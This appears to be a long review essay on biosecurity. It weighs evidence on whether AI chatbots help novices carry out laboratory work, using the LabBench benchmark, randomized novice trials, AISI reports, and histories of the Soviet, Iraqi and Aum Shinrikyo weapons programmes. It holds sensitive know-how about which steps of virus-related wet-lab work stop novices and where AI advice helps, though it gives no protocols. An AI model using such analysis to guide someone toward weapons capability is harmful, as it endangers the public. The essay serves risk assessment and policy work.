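A scientist who has read the data correctly still has to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the similarly named LAB-Bench, tests models on 20 such decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon all work for Gamow Labs, a company that wants to produce this kind of data for AI developers. The company therefore benefits if models do badly on the test and more such data looks like the remedy.

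Reilly and colleagues built each task in the following way:

1. They found a point in a laboratory's records at which scientists had made a decision.
2. They gave the model the records from before that point and withheld the scientists' interpretation and decision.
3. They wrote about 20 pass-or-fail criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.
4. They reworked any task that a model could pass trivially, and had biologists check all of them.

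The instructions did not point out which records mattered. The models had to find that out for themselves, as a scientist would.

Five AI agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, a difference far too small to rank one above the other. The other three met between 18.4% and 29.6%. The agents mostly failed the same criteria, including 182 of the 406 that no agent met.

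The agents were better at describing evidence than at acting on it. They met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit to or rank something. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them.

These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Reilly and colleagues report no score for human scientists in their article, and they deliberately made the easy tasks harder. The criteria also depend on what one laboratory chose to do. Good scientists can disagree about the next experiment, so a model could lose marks for a sensible choice that the laboratory did not make. Checking by biologists reduces this problem but may not remove it.

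### What a one-sentence hint can do

Reilly and colleagues worried that some criteria might be unreasonable, so they retested GPT-6 Astra on five key decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding a sentence that pointed towards relevant evidence without giving the answer. The model got all five decisions right. Its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%, although on one task it rose only from 35% to 40%.

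In one task, a drug killed cells and also set off an unusually strong chemical signal inside them. The records did not show whether the signal caused the cells to die or just happened at the same time. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. The hint was to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from something that only happens alongside the effect. With it, GPT-6 Astra met 15 of 20 criteria, up from 4.

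The researchers ran each hinted task only once and did not report repeating the tasks without a hint, so some answers might have improved anyway. But luck is unlikely to explain all five improvements. If the model had a 20% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt, it would get all five right about 1 time in 3,000. A hint might also work partly by making the model think harder, which the researchers could have tested with an irrelevant hint of the same length.

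Reilly and colleagues conclude that the model already has the knowledge but does not reliably use it. That seems right if "knowledge" means facts about biology. But the people who wrote the hints knew what the laboratory had decided, and they used that to choose what the model should focus on. A friend who whispered the right maxim to Ryle's chess player at the right moment would greatly improve his game without making him a good player. Knowing what matters in the records is a large part of what separates an experienced scientist from a beginner.

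The result also suggests that giving a model this judgement may take less effort than years of laboratory work would imply. General advice such as "test causes first" could go into a model's instructions or training. Such advice would help less if every new decision needed a different hint from someone who already knew the answer.

### What the scores say about tacit knowledge

The tests are good evidence that models already have some relational tacit knowledge, or can work out answers that serve the same purpose. Experts chose problems whose solutions they thought were hard to find, and models solved about half of them. It is much less clear that the solutions were missing from the training data. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a large collection of scientific documents. No virologist could search that much text in a lifetime, let alone in half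 an hour. A model may therefore be able to draw on a remark in an obscure thesis that a scientist at the bench would be unlikely to find.

That distinction matters for premise 2. Knowledge that is unwritten and knowledge that is written somewhere nobody looks are the same to a person who needs the answer, and a high VCT score does not distinguish between them. If models do well mainly because they have read widely, they should still struggle with techniques too new to have been published, as Collins and Thorne expect. A test limited to recent techniques could check this.

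A written question also helps whoever answers it, because the examiner has already picked out the detail that matters, such as the capacitor being on the bench. The people whose lasers failed had no reason to mention it. A novice today might type only that the laser will not fire, and the model would then have to ask the right questions. It cannot do this in the VCT, where it has to answer straight away. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed conversations from a 2025 trial with novices in a real laboratory and found that the models of the time did much worse with poorly written prompts.

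None of these tests involves handling anything. Even a model that only has to control automated equipment can do much worse in the laboratory than on screen. In AI Scientists' Last Exam, the benchmark that connects models to laboratory machines, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for improving recipes in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment, according to DeepTech深科技. Real machines add measurement errors and small inaccuracies.

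The experts' own scores show how loosely these tests track practical ability. Virologists averaged 22% on the VCT, though they can do laboratory work. A novice with no laboratory experience could score higher by copying correct answers from a model.

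## Controlled trials with novices in real laboratories

A novice who gets correct instructions from a model still has to carry them out at the bench. Controlled trials that test whether novices can do this take months to prepare, and only one large trial has reported its methods and results in full.

### 153 novices and 39 sessions

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran it, gives a short account in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the details. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects, so some may already have known the relevant science.

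Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many people would complete all three of what they called the core tasks. For safety, they used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and LLMs. Both groups could search the web, read scientific papers and online forums, and watch YouTube, but they could not post on forums or email or message anyone for help. The LLM group also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that companies normally add to block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group.

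The participants received safety training, a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instruction in laboratory technique. They had to work out the rest, including which materials to request from a list that contained irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as many times as they liked.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code numbers and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. This blinding kept the researchers from favouring either group when they had to change the rules. For example, after the sessions had ended, they cut the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original value because they had supplied too little material for the original target. They made this change before they knew who was in which group.

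### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide mainly because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. If two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have risen from 0.79 to about 1.2. With five successes in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant on the test the researchers used.

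The researchers had expected many more people to finish. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference (its statistical power). Using the 6.6% success rate they actually saw in the internet group, they calculate that the power was only 36% if LLMs doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, and 73% if LLMs tripled the odds, raising it to about 17%.

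The trial is more informative about the absolute difference between the groups. The LLM group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This result makes a gain of more than about seven points unlikely for these people, tasks and models, and the 22-point gain in the original plan very unlikely.

The trial shows fairly clearly that a typical novice with a chatbot can't now do this work, since about 95% of them could not. But it can't rule out a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13%, which may matter more to someone worried about a large number of attempts, because it would produce twice as many successes.

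### Cell culture and partial progress

More people completed cell culture, the core task in which participants kept human cells alive and growing over several generations. In the LLM group 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance rules, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025).

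The second comparison is weaker than it looks. It leaves out people who stopped coming after the random assignment, possibly because of how the work was going. The researchers also tested only for a benefit from LLMs, not for harm, which halves the *P* value here, and they did not adjust for testing several tasks. If LLMs had no effect on any of four independent tasks, the chance of at least one *P* value below 0.05 would still be about 19%. However, the LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Together these results make a modest benefit likely.

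More than half of the novices in the internet group managed cell culture with neither a mentor nor an AI model. The researchers had expected it to be difficult, because it relies on careful handling and a practised eye, and scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. The result supports the point by Jia and colleagues that beginners can pick up some tacit skills quickly.

On the introductory task, measuring small amounts of liquid accurately, 82% of the LLM group and 78% of the internet group succeeded. On each of the other three tasks, between 7% and 18% of each group succeeded. The LLM group did slightly better on two of these and slightly worse on the third. Some of these comparisons are not independent, because participants could attempt one of the later tasks only after succeeding with their cells. The LLM group's lead on that task may partly reflect that more of its members qualified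 to try it.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks and between people. The model estimates that LLMs would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% would succeed with LLMs, but anything from 15% to 52% is plausible.

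The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. It also generalises to a "typical" task from only five tasks. Still, it uses much more of the data than the main result, and it gives about an 86% probability that LLMs help at least a little.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the control group reached the step. These results aren't independent, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to the end. Part of the lead came from the LLM group starting the tasks more often. The researchers estimated the probability that LLMs helped people get further on each task separately, and the estimates ranged from 81% to 96%.

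Someone who has only eight weeks and gets further without finishing has still failed. With more time they might finish, because someone who has reached a late step may need only a few more attempts. We can't tell from the trial how many of these people would have finished eventually.

### Who succeeded, and what they found useful

The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. At least five people in the internet group and at least four in the LLM group completed both of the two hardest core tasks. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, one or two people in the internet group and about two in the LLM group would have completed both. Some novices in both groups were evidently much better suited to the work, or more persistent, than others.

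Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning partly captured this difference. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, and access to LLMs with about 1.8 times the odds. The reasoning result is only a correlation, and participants took the test at the end of the trial, but it suggests that who uses the model may matter as much as whether they have one.

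The LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. People who used LLMs more did not clearly do better. The estimated effect of heavier use on success at cell culture was positive but very uncertain, and the number of images people uploaded made no visible difference. Between the second week and the eighth, the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them.

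Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. The researchers suggest that demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than written advice, which is close to Polanyi's view of how apprentices learn. The comparison may understate how helpful people found LLMs a little, because their votes could be split among three companies' products, while YouTube was a single option. The answers are also self-reported, and people don't always judge accurately what helped them.

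### How much of the failure was bad advice

To test whether the low success rates meant that practical skill was the main barrier, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task that includes a step requiring no manual skill. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to decide which of the available materials to use and how to use them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

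In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the LLM group requested materials for this task. The trial's researchers recorded 56 of those 60 as requesting the correct ones, and 12 eventually succeeded. On those figures, only 21% of the people who chose the right materials completed the task, which suggests a serious lack of practical skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were correct, and their notebooks showed that many went on to use the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified everyone by what they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong materials, and another four had chosen the right materials but an approach that would not work. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did, about twice the original share.

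The 41% is best treated as an upper estimate of how well a typical participant would have done at the bench with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. People who checked their choice carefully may also have worked more carefully at the bench, so the 29 were probably better than average at both choosing and bench work.

Using only the last attempt could create a further bias. Someone might choose a workable approach, fail through clumsiness, blame the approach and switch to one that could not work. The new analysis would count that person as having chosen badly, although the original problem was practical skill. It could also make the opposite error by counting someone as unskilled who found a workable approach only in the final week and had little time to practise it.

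The success rate at the bench for all 60 people depends on how the other 31 would have done with a workable approach. If none of them would have succeeded, it would be 20%. If they would have done as well as the 29, it would be 41%, and about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The true rate is probably somewhere in between. Even among the 29, 17 failed, so practical difficulties remained after people had made the right choice.

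These figures describe only the LLM group. To tell whether the models led more or fewer people to a workable approach than the internet did, we would need figures for the internet group based on the same reading of the notebooks. The trial's researchers found that the LLM group made its first requests for materials sooner, but that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. That comparison relies on the original classification of requests, which Rodriguez and colleagues found too generous for the LLM group.

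The reanalysis changes how far the trial supports the argument from missing skill. Some participants failed because their plan was wrong, and even perfect manual skill would not have helped them. The models had given incorrect advice on a problem that people can solve on paper, so this was a failure of explicit knowledge or reasoning. Developers can correct such failures by building better models, without recording anyone's craft.

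Rodriguez and colleagues report that this has begun to happen. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and they handle poorly written prompts much better. The researchers therefore think future trials could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and a new trial would have to measure how much more novices achieve when the advice is better.

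### A small study that watched people work

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five used the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and five used only the internet. Their task, a common and harmless one, was to get bacteria to make a human protein. It took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's.

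On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded but only one of the four remaining people without it did.

With groups this small, chance could easily produce such a result. If four of the ten people were going to succeed with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Even if all five people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded and only two of the five in the other group had, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to establish it.

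The published account is inconsistent about the results after two attempts. It reports that one more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring the totals to four of five with ChatGPT and two of five in the internet group. But it also gives the internet group's total as three of five. The gap after two attempts was therefore either the same as after the first or half as large.

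Staff also helped people who were stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt, while trying not to give away the next step. They gave brief guidance before a second attempt. People who would have given up could carry on, so the researchers saw more of the work, but the results do not show what either group could have done alone. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against taking the internet group's fairly good results at face value.

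The most useful findings came from watching volunteers use the models. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, thinking that untrained people might prefer it to text. Volunteers found it distracting and generally went back to written instructions. The model also invented details of the equipment and frequently told people to press a red button on machines that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem. Switching to o1, with its "deep research" mode, seemed to solve this, but people then complained that the long, detailed answers slowed them down.

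A written test could easily miss both problems. An instruction to press a red button that the machine doesn't have looks fine to anyone who can't see the machine, and an examiner may give a long answer high marks for being thorough. Both are also problems with explicit instructions, like the bad advice in the larger trial, rather than with tacit skill.

### How hard the task should be

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a good uplift study needs a task that very few people can complete without AI. If most of the comparison group succeeds, AI can improve the success rate only a little. Their own task was too easy by this standard.

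The Cambridge trial had the opposite problem. Only 6.6% of its internet group completed the core tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement but produced hardly any successes to compare. With a task this hard, an enormous effect from AI, such as an increase from almost nobody to 40%, would be easy to detect, but a moderate effect would not. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, compared with only about 31 for a doubling from 30%.

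One way to avoid this dilemma is to measure progress through a series of stages, some easy and some hard. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. The Cambridge trial partly did this by supplying materials for some tasks, so people did not have to rely on their own earlier work. But someone may do well on separate segments and still be unable to complete the whole project.

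Romero-Severson and colleagues go further, arguing that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer rich descriptions of what happens at each stage. Variation between people is a good reason to use larger groups, but random assignment is designed to deal with it. Without random assignment, nobody could tell whether the people with AI succeeded because of the model or because they were more able to begin with. Descriptions are better at explaining why a model helped or failed, as the red-button problem shows.

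### The UK government's laboratory studies

The UK's AI Security Institute has also studied novices in laboratories. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to an LLM. It does not say how many people took part, how many succeeded, or how a group without an LLM performed.

The statement that novices *can* succeed is true if even one novice succeeded. In the Cambridge trial, five novices completed all three core tasks without any AI, so a novice succeeding with an LLM does not show that the LLM made the difference. AISI's studies may well have had a comparison group, and it hopes to publish more of the results. Until it does, the statement is evidence that some novices could do the tasks, but it provides little evidence about uplift.

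AISI also reports that people who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The Cambridge trial found no clear link, though its estimate was too uncertain to rule one out. Such a correlation could also arise without the model helping, because someone who gives up early will ask fewer questions, and a determined person may both ask more and work harder at the bench.

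AISI's one detailed figure for novices comes from a written task in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for a virology procedure, with either LLMs or only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher with LLMs (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI judges such plans with a scoring guide and has had only selected plans tested in a real laboratory.

These are odds, so the success rates would differ by less. If 10% of people wrote a feasible plan with the internet, odds 4.7 times higher would mean that about 34% did with LLMs. If 50% did with the internet, about 82% would with LLMs, or 1.6 times as many. Either would be a large effect on planning. But the participants did not have to carry out their plans, so the result does not show how many could have.

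### Comparing what the studies measured

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any AI evaluation measured and what claims that supports. In her example, a model can find errors added to a published laboratory procedure, but this is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

The Cambridge trial measured how well volunteers, mostly young and educated, did on separate tasks when working alone for up to 156 hours. They did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. A real attempt would be harder in these respects, so even the nine people who finished had not shown that they could carry out a complete project.

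In other respects, the trial may underestimate what people could do. Participants could not study between sessions or ask another person for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, adds in a post for the AI testing organisation METR that a trial measures the combined effect of a model's ability and its users' ability to get help from it. Many people may take a long time to learn to use a new model well. He concludes that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI.

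*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares the Cambridge results with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose novices were far more accurate on computer-based tasks when they had LLMs. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work. That may be true, but the review overstates the contrast by quoting the odds ratio for the digital tasks. The risk ratios are about 3.4 for those tasks and 1.4 for a typical laboratory task. The two studies also used different people and tasks.

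The division between digital and physical work cannot be the whole explanation either. The step that Rodriguez and colleagues examined was entirely digital, yet 31 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials ended up with an approach that could not work. Some digital problems were too hard for the models of the time, or for novices using them.

The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Cambridge researchers looked for this pattern in cell culture and did not find it, but they had deliberately recruited people with little experience, so they could compare novices only with slightly more experienced ones. Their trial provides almost no evidence about graduate students or working scientists.

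### Trials of models that are already out of date

The Cambridge results reflect the AI available in the summer of 2025. Participants did most of their work without GPT-5, which became available about two weeks before the end, or Claude Opus 4.1, which became available in the final week. METR counts four launches of leading models during the trial. Developers had released newer models by the time the full results came out in February 2026.

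No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best current evidence on those models is indirect. They give better advice than earlier models on at least some of the decisions that people failed at in 2025, and they score higher on written tests. The closest measurement of what novices can do at the bench with AI still comes from a trial of models that are more than a year old.

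Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside the quicker written tests that companies can repeat for each new model. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that later trials could be quicker now that researchers have run one.

Frequent trials would still need to be large. At the same cost per person, a trial with 250 people in each group would cost about $6 million, though the figure might be lower because many costs are fixed. The first trial has made planning easier because researchers now have a measured success rate for novices without AI. They can use it to choose tasks of suitable difficulty and work out how many people they need.

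## What past weapons programmes show about the need for skill

The novices in the laboratory trials worked alone for a few weeks on separate tasks. Whole weapons programmes have had years, paid staff and large budgets, and many still went badly. Their history is the most direct evidence on premise 1 of the argument from missing skill, that certain dangerous work needs tacit skill. Historians and sociologists have mostly studied this history by asking how organisations learn, and this section covers only that question.

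### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". People often say they can't be, and that disarmament therefore can't last. Textbook physics would survive disarmament, but designers also rely on know-how that exists only in people. If they stopped working and trained no successors, that know-how would be lost, and a later government would have to go through something like the original invention again.

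The two sociologists set out their evidence for general readers the same summer in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Some physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project had expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

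Copying was also slow. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. By the 1990s, American designers had computer programs with up to a million lines of code, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the country.

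The Soviet delay does not clearly show how much skill mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by the war, and nobody knows how long the work would have taken if Fuchs had sent a skilled team instead of a document.

A second American laboratory, Livermore, provides a better comparison. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, points out that its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos when they started in 1952, and no shortage of money or industry, but their first two tests failed. However, the designers were deliberately trying something new. Their failures show that good documents and good scientists don't guarantee success with an unfamiliar design. They don't show that the designers would have failed to copy an existing one.

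A more serious objection to uninvention is that the countries in these examples all succeeded in the end. Dennis, writing in an American intelligence journal, concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. The Soviet and British teams largely created their own know-how rather than obtaining the Americans'. MacKenzie and Spinardi allow for this, since they say only that reinvention would be much harder than people think. They add that their research does not rule out somebody building a crude device fairly quickly.

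Reinvention might also be easier than the original invention, because equipment can take over work that once required skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. A government that returned to nuclear weapons after fifty years would no longer have its designers, but it would have much better tools.

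Later work has come to treat skill as one factor among several. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes "unmaking" a whole weapons complex by taking apart its materials and institutions, changing how people think about the weapons, and letting the tacit knowledge fade.

### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made the fullest case that a lack of know-how limits biological weapons too. She spent two years in Kazakhstan studying the remains of the Soviet programme, and interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) sets out the argument, and her 2014 book of nearly the same name extends it to five programmes. She thinks governments have worried too much about who can get hold of materials, equipment and publications, and too little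 about whether the people who have them can work together and learn.

One episode closely resembles the cases in Collins's studies of lasers and sapphire. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent extensive written instructions and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until a team of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

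This is good evidence that documents were not enough, because the plant had trained staff, samples and the backing of a superpower. But much of the three years of adaptation was spent finding out what would work at Stepnogorsk, which nobody at either site knew, rather than passing on know-how the designers already had. Neither a better manual nor more visits would have shortened that part.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation relies heavily on communal knowledge, which tends to disappear when a team splits up because no single member has all of it. She thinks secrecy does lasting harm to a programme because it keeps groups apart and forces them to move. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, lost know-how when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

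The table gives her account of the five programmes, with spending as her book estimates it.

| Programme | Time and money | Result | What went wrong in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Several working weapons, but not the new generation planned in the 1970s | Secrecy, scattered sites, political interference, faked results |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | A small arsenal that did not satisfy the military | Low priority, frequent reorganisation, about a dozen agencies involved in decisions |
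| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | No effective weapon | Staff chosen for loyalty, violent interference |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only | A director who used the programme for personal gain |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Failure at every stage | Inexperienced staff, punishment for failure, disruptive moves |

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, was apparently surprised by how hard it was to make biological weapons. He speculated that American talk of how easy they were to make was disinformation meant to trick terrorist groups into wasting their time.

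### What counts as success

*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains four reviews of the book, along with its author's reply. The reviewers admired the book, but two of them, the political scientists Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, raised problems that affect how much the cases can prove.

Hymans complained that the book never clearly defines success. The Soviet programme was still struggling to make proper battlefield weapons in the 1980s, but he thought an accidental release from one of its facilities in 1979 could have killed tens of thousands of people. He was not reassured to see such a programme classed as falling short. He also pointed out that the South African programme achieved its masters' main aim of supplying death squads.

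Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. She added that a lethal agent isn't a weapon until people have developed and tested a way to deliver it. Of the five programmes, only the Soviet and American ones met this standard.

That reply changes the thesis. Two of the five programmes succeeded, so lack of know-how did not prevent large, rich states from building weapons. It made them slower and more wasteful, much as Dennis says of nuclear weapons. The definition also excludes attacks that cause only local harm, such as one by a religious cult in Oregon in 1984. That exclusion is acceptable if the concern is mass casualties, but the record of failure is less reassuring about smaller attacks.

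### Five cases and many causes

Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if, as the book claims, its structure was the "complete opposite" of what it needed. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists somewhere to hide from Moscow, a protection Iraqi scientists did not have from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that South Africa's programme had complete freedom from political control and wasted it. She credited what progress the Soviet programme made to a few directors and politicians who overcame its defects.

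Either of them could be right about the Soviet Union. The disagreement shows how easily the same feature of a programme can count as an obstacle or a help once the outcome is known. The book's framework has about eight factors, from management style to the timing of foreign aid. Even if each factor could only be good or bad, there would be 256 possible combinations, but there are only five cases. Montgomery wanted a table comparing the programmes on every factor, to see which were necessary for success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the factors interact in such complex ways that a table might oversimplify them. That may be true, but it also makes the theory hard to prove wrong.

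A second difficulty is that a programme can fail because of bad management rather than missing tacit knowledge. If a director steals the budget, his programme will fail however well its staff know their work. If staff fake results because they fear punishment, complete written instructions would not stop them. Much of the evidence in the table shows that weapons programmes are hard to run, especially in secret. Only some of it, above all the Stepnogorsk case, shows that they lacked skill.

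Secrecy also limits the evidence, because researchers can study only the programmes that governments admitted to, defectors described or inspectors uncovered. They would miss a small programme that worked well and was never discovered, as well as the many attempts that people may have given up within a month. Missing the hidden successes would make weapons look harder to build than they are, while missing the abandoned attempts would make them look easier.

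The rarity of biological attacks is also poor evidence of how well a lack of skill would stop someone who wanted to carry one out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Most of those people would have more relevant skill than Aum's staff did. The obvious explanation is that hardly any of them want to hurt anyone.

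### Whether synthetic biology removes the need for skill

Most of these programmes ended decades ago, and biology has changed since. Some advocates of synthetic biology said early on that it would remove the need for craft skill in engineering living things. In a 2009 article, Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, two political scientists then at MIT, called synthetic biology "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" and therefore on an important barrier to biological weapons.

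Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, quote that passage as an example of a "myth", by which they mean a misleading assumption that influences policy. They state that they are not denying there is a threat. They drew on years of attending scientific and security meetings and on a workshop with 23 specialists.

Their main objection is that a technology made of standard parts can still be hard to build and use. The parts of an aeroplane are well understood, but a member of the public can't build one and fly it. Engineering reduces the need for some craft skills and creates a need for others, such as finding faults in a complicated system.

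Beginners have also struggled with laboratory work. Students from different subjects compete each year in iGEM, an international contest to engineer living cells. Senior academics usually guide the teams, and students with biological training tend to do most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn some laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to master the basics. An observer of two teams saw many failed experiments and found that standard parts often did not work as described. At an amateur laboratory in Manchester, the hardest part of one project was measuring out small amounts of liquid, which the more experienced members said had taken them weeks to learn.

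Jefferson and colleagues noticed that the more synthetic biologists insist their field has become true engineering that anyone can do, the more dangerous it sounds. Admitting that it still depends on craft makes it sound safer but less revolutionary. Researchers looking for funding and policymakers looking for threats can therefore both have reasons to exaggerate how easy synthetic biology is.

One of the three had already taken a more qualified position in a paper they cite, where Revill and Jefferson argue that changes in science and technology, especially in communications, have led to a "partial erosion" of some aspects of tacit knowledge. This seems the most defensible of the three views, because some types of tacit knowledge are easier to pass on than others. A forum post can share a trick that someone forgot to publish, and a video can show a movement that is hard to describe, but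 neither can convey what a team learns from years of working together.

The need for tacit skill may have partly eroded, but it is unclear by how much. Assessments from before 2014, when there was far less instructional video and no useful chatbot, may be badly out of date.

### The argument restated for AI

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI recently applied the older argument to chatbots. She argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring, not from reading, even if a model has read the entire internet. She stresses that delicate procedures rely on muscle and sensory memory.

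This is surely right as a general description of how scientists learn, but it is too strong as a claim about what people need, at least for some skills. Many novices in the Cambridge trial learned cell culture without a mentor. The trial also supports her, though, because so few of them completed all the core tasks.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a beginner can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and that even perfect instructions are only explicit knowledge, which the user has to adapt to the local water, equipment and supplies. The first problem shrinks as models make fewer mistakes, which they already do, but the second would remain even if they made none. She also objects that people who think AI can overcome the barrier define tacit knowledge narrowly, as tips that somebody could write down, and so leave out knowledge held by a team or an organisation.

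That objection is fair, but the communal knowledge of the Soviet programme belonged to an organisation of thousands of people trying to make weapons on an industrial scale for an army. Someone with a smaller aim might need less of it. The historical programmes cannot show how much less, because nearly all of them had large aims.

### A self-taught attacker

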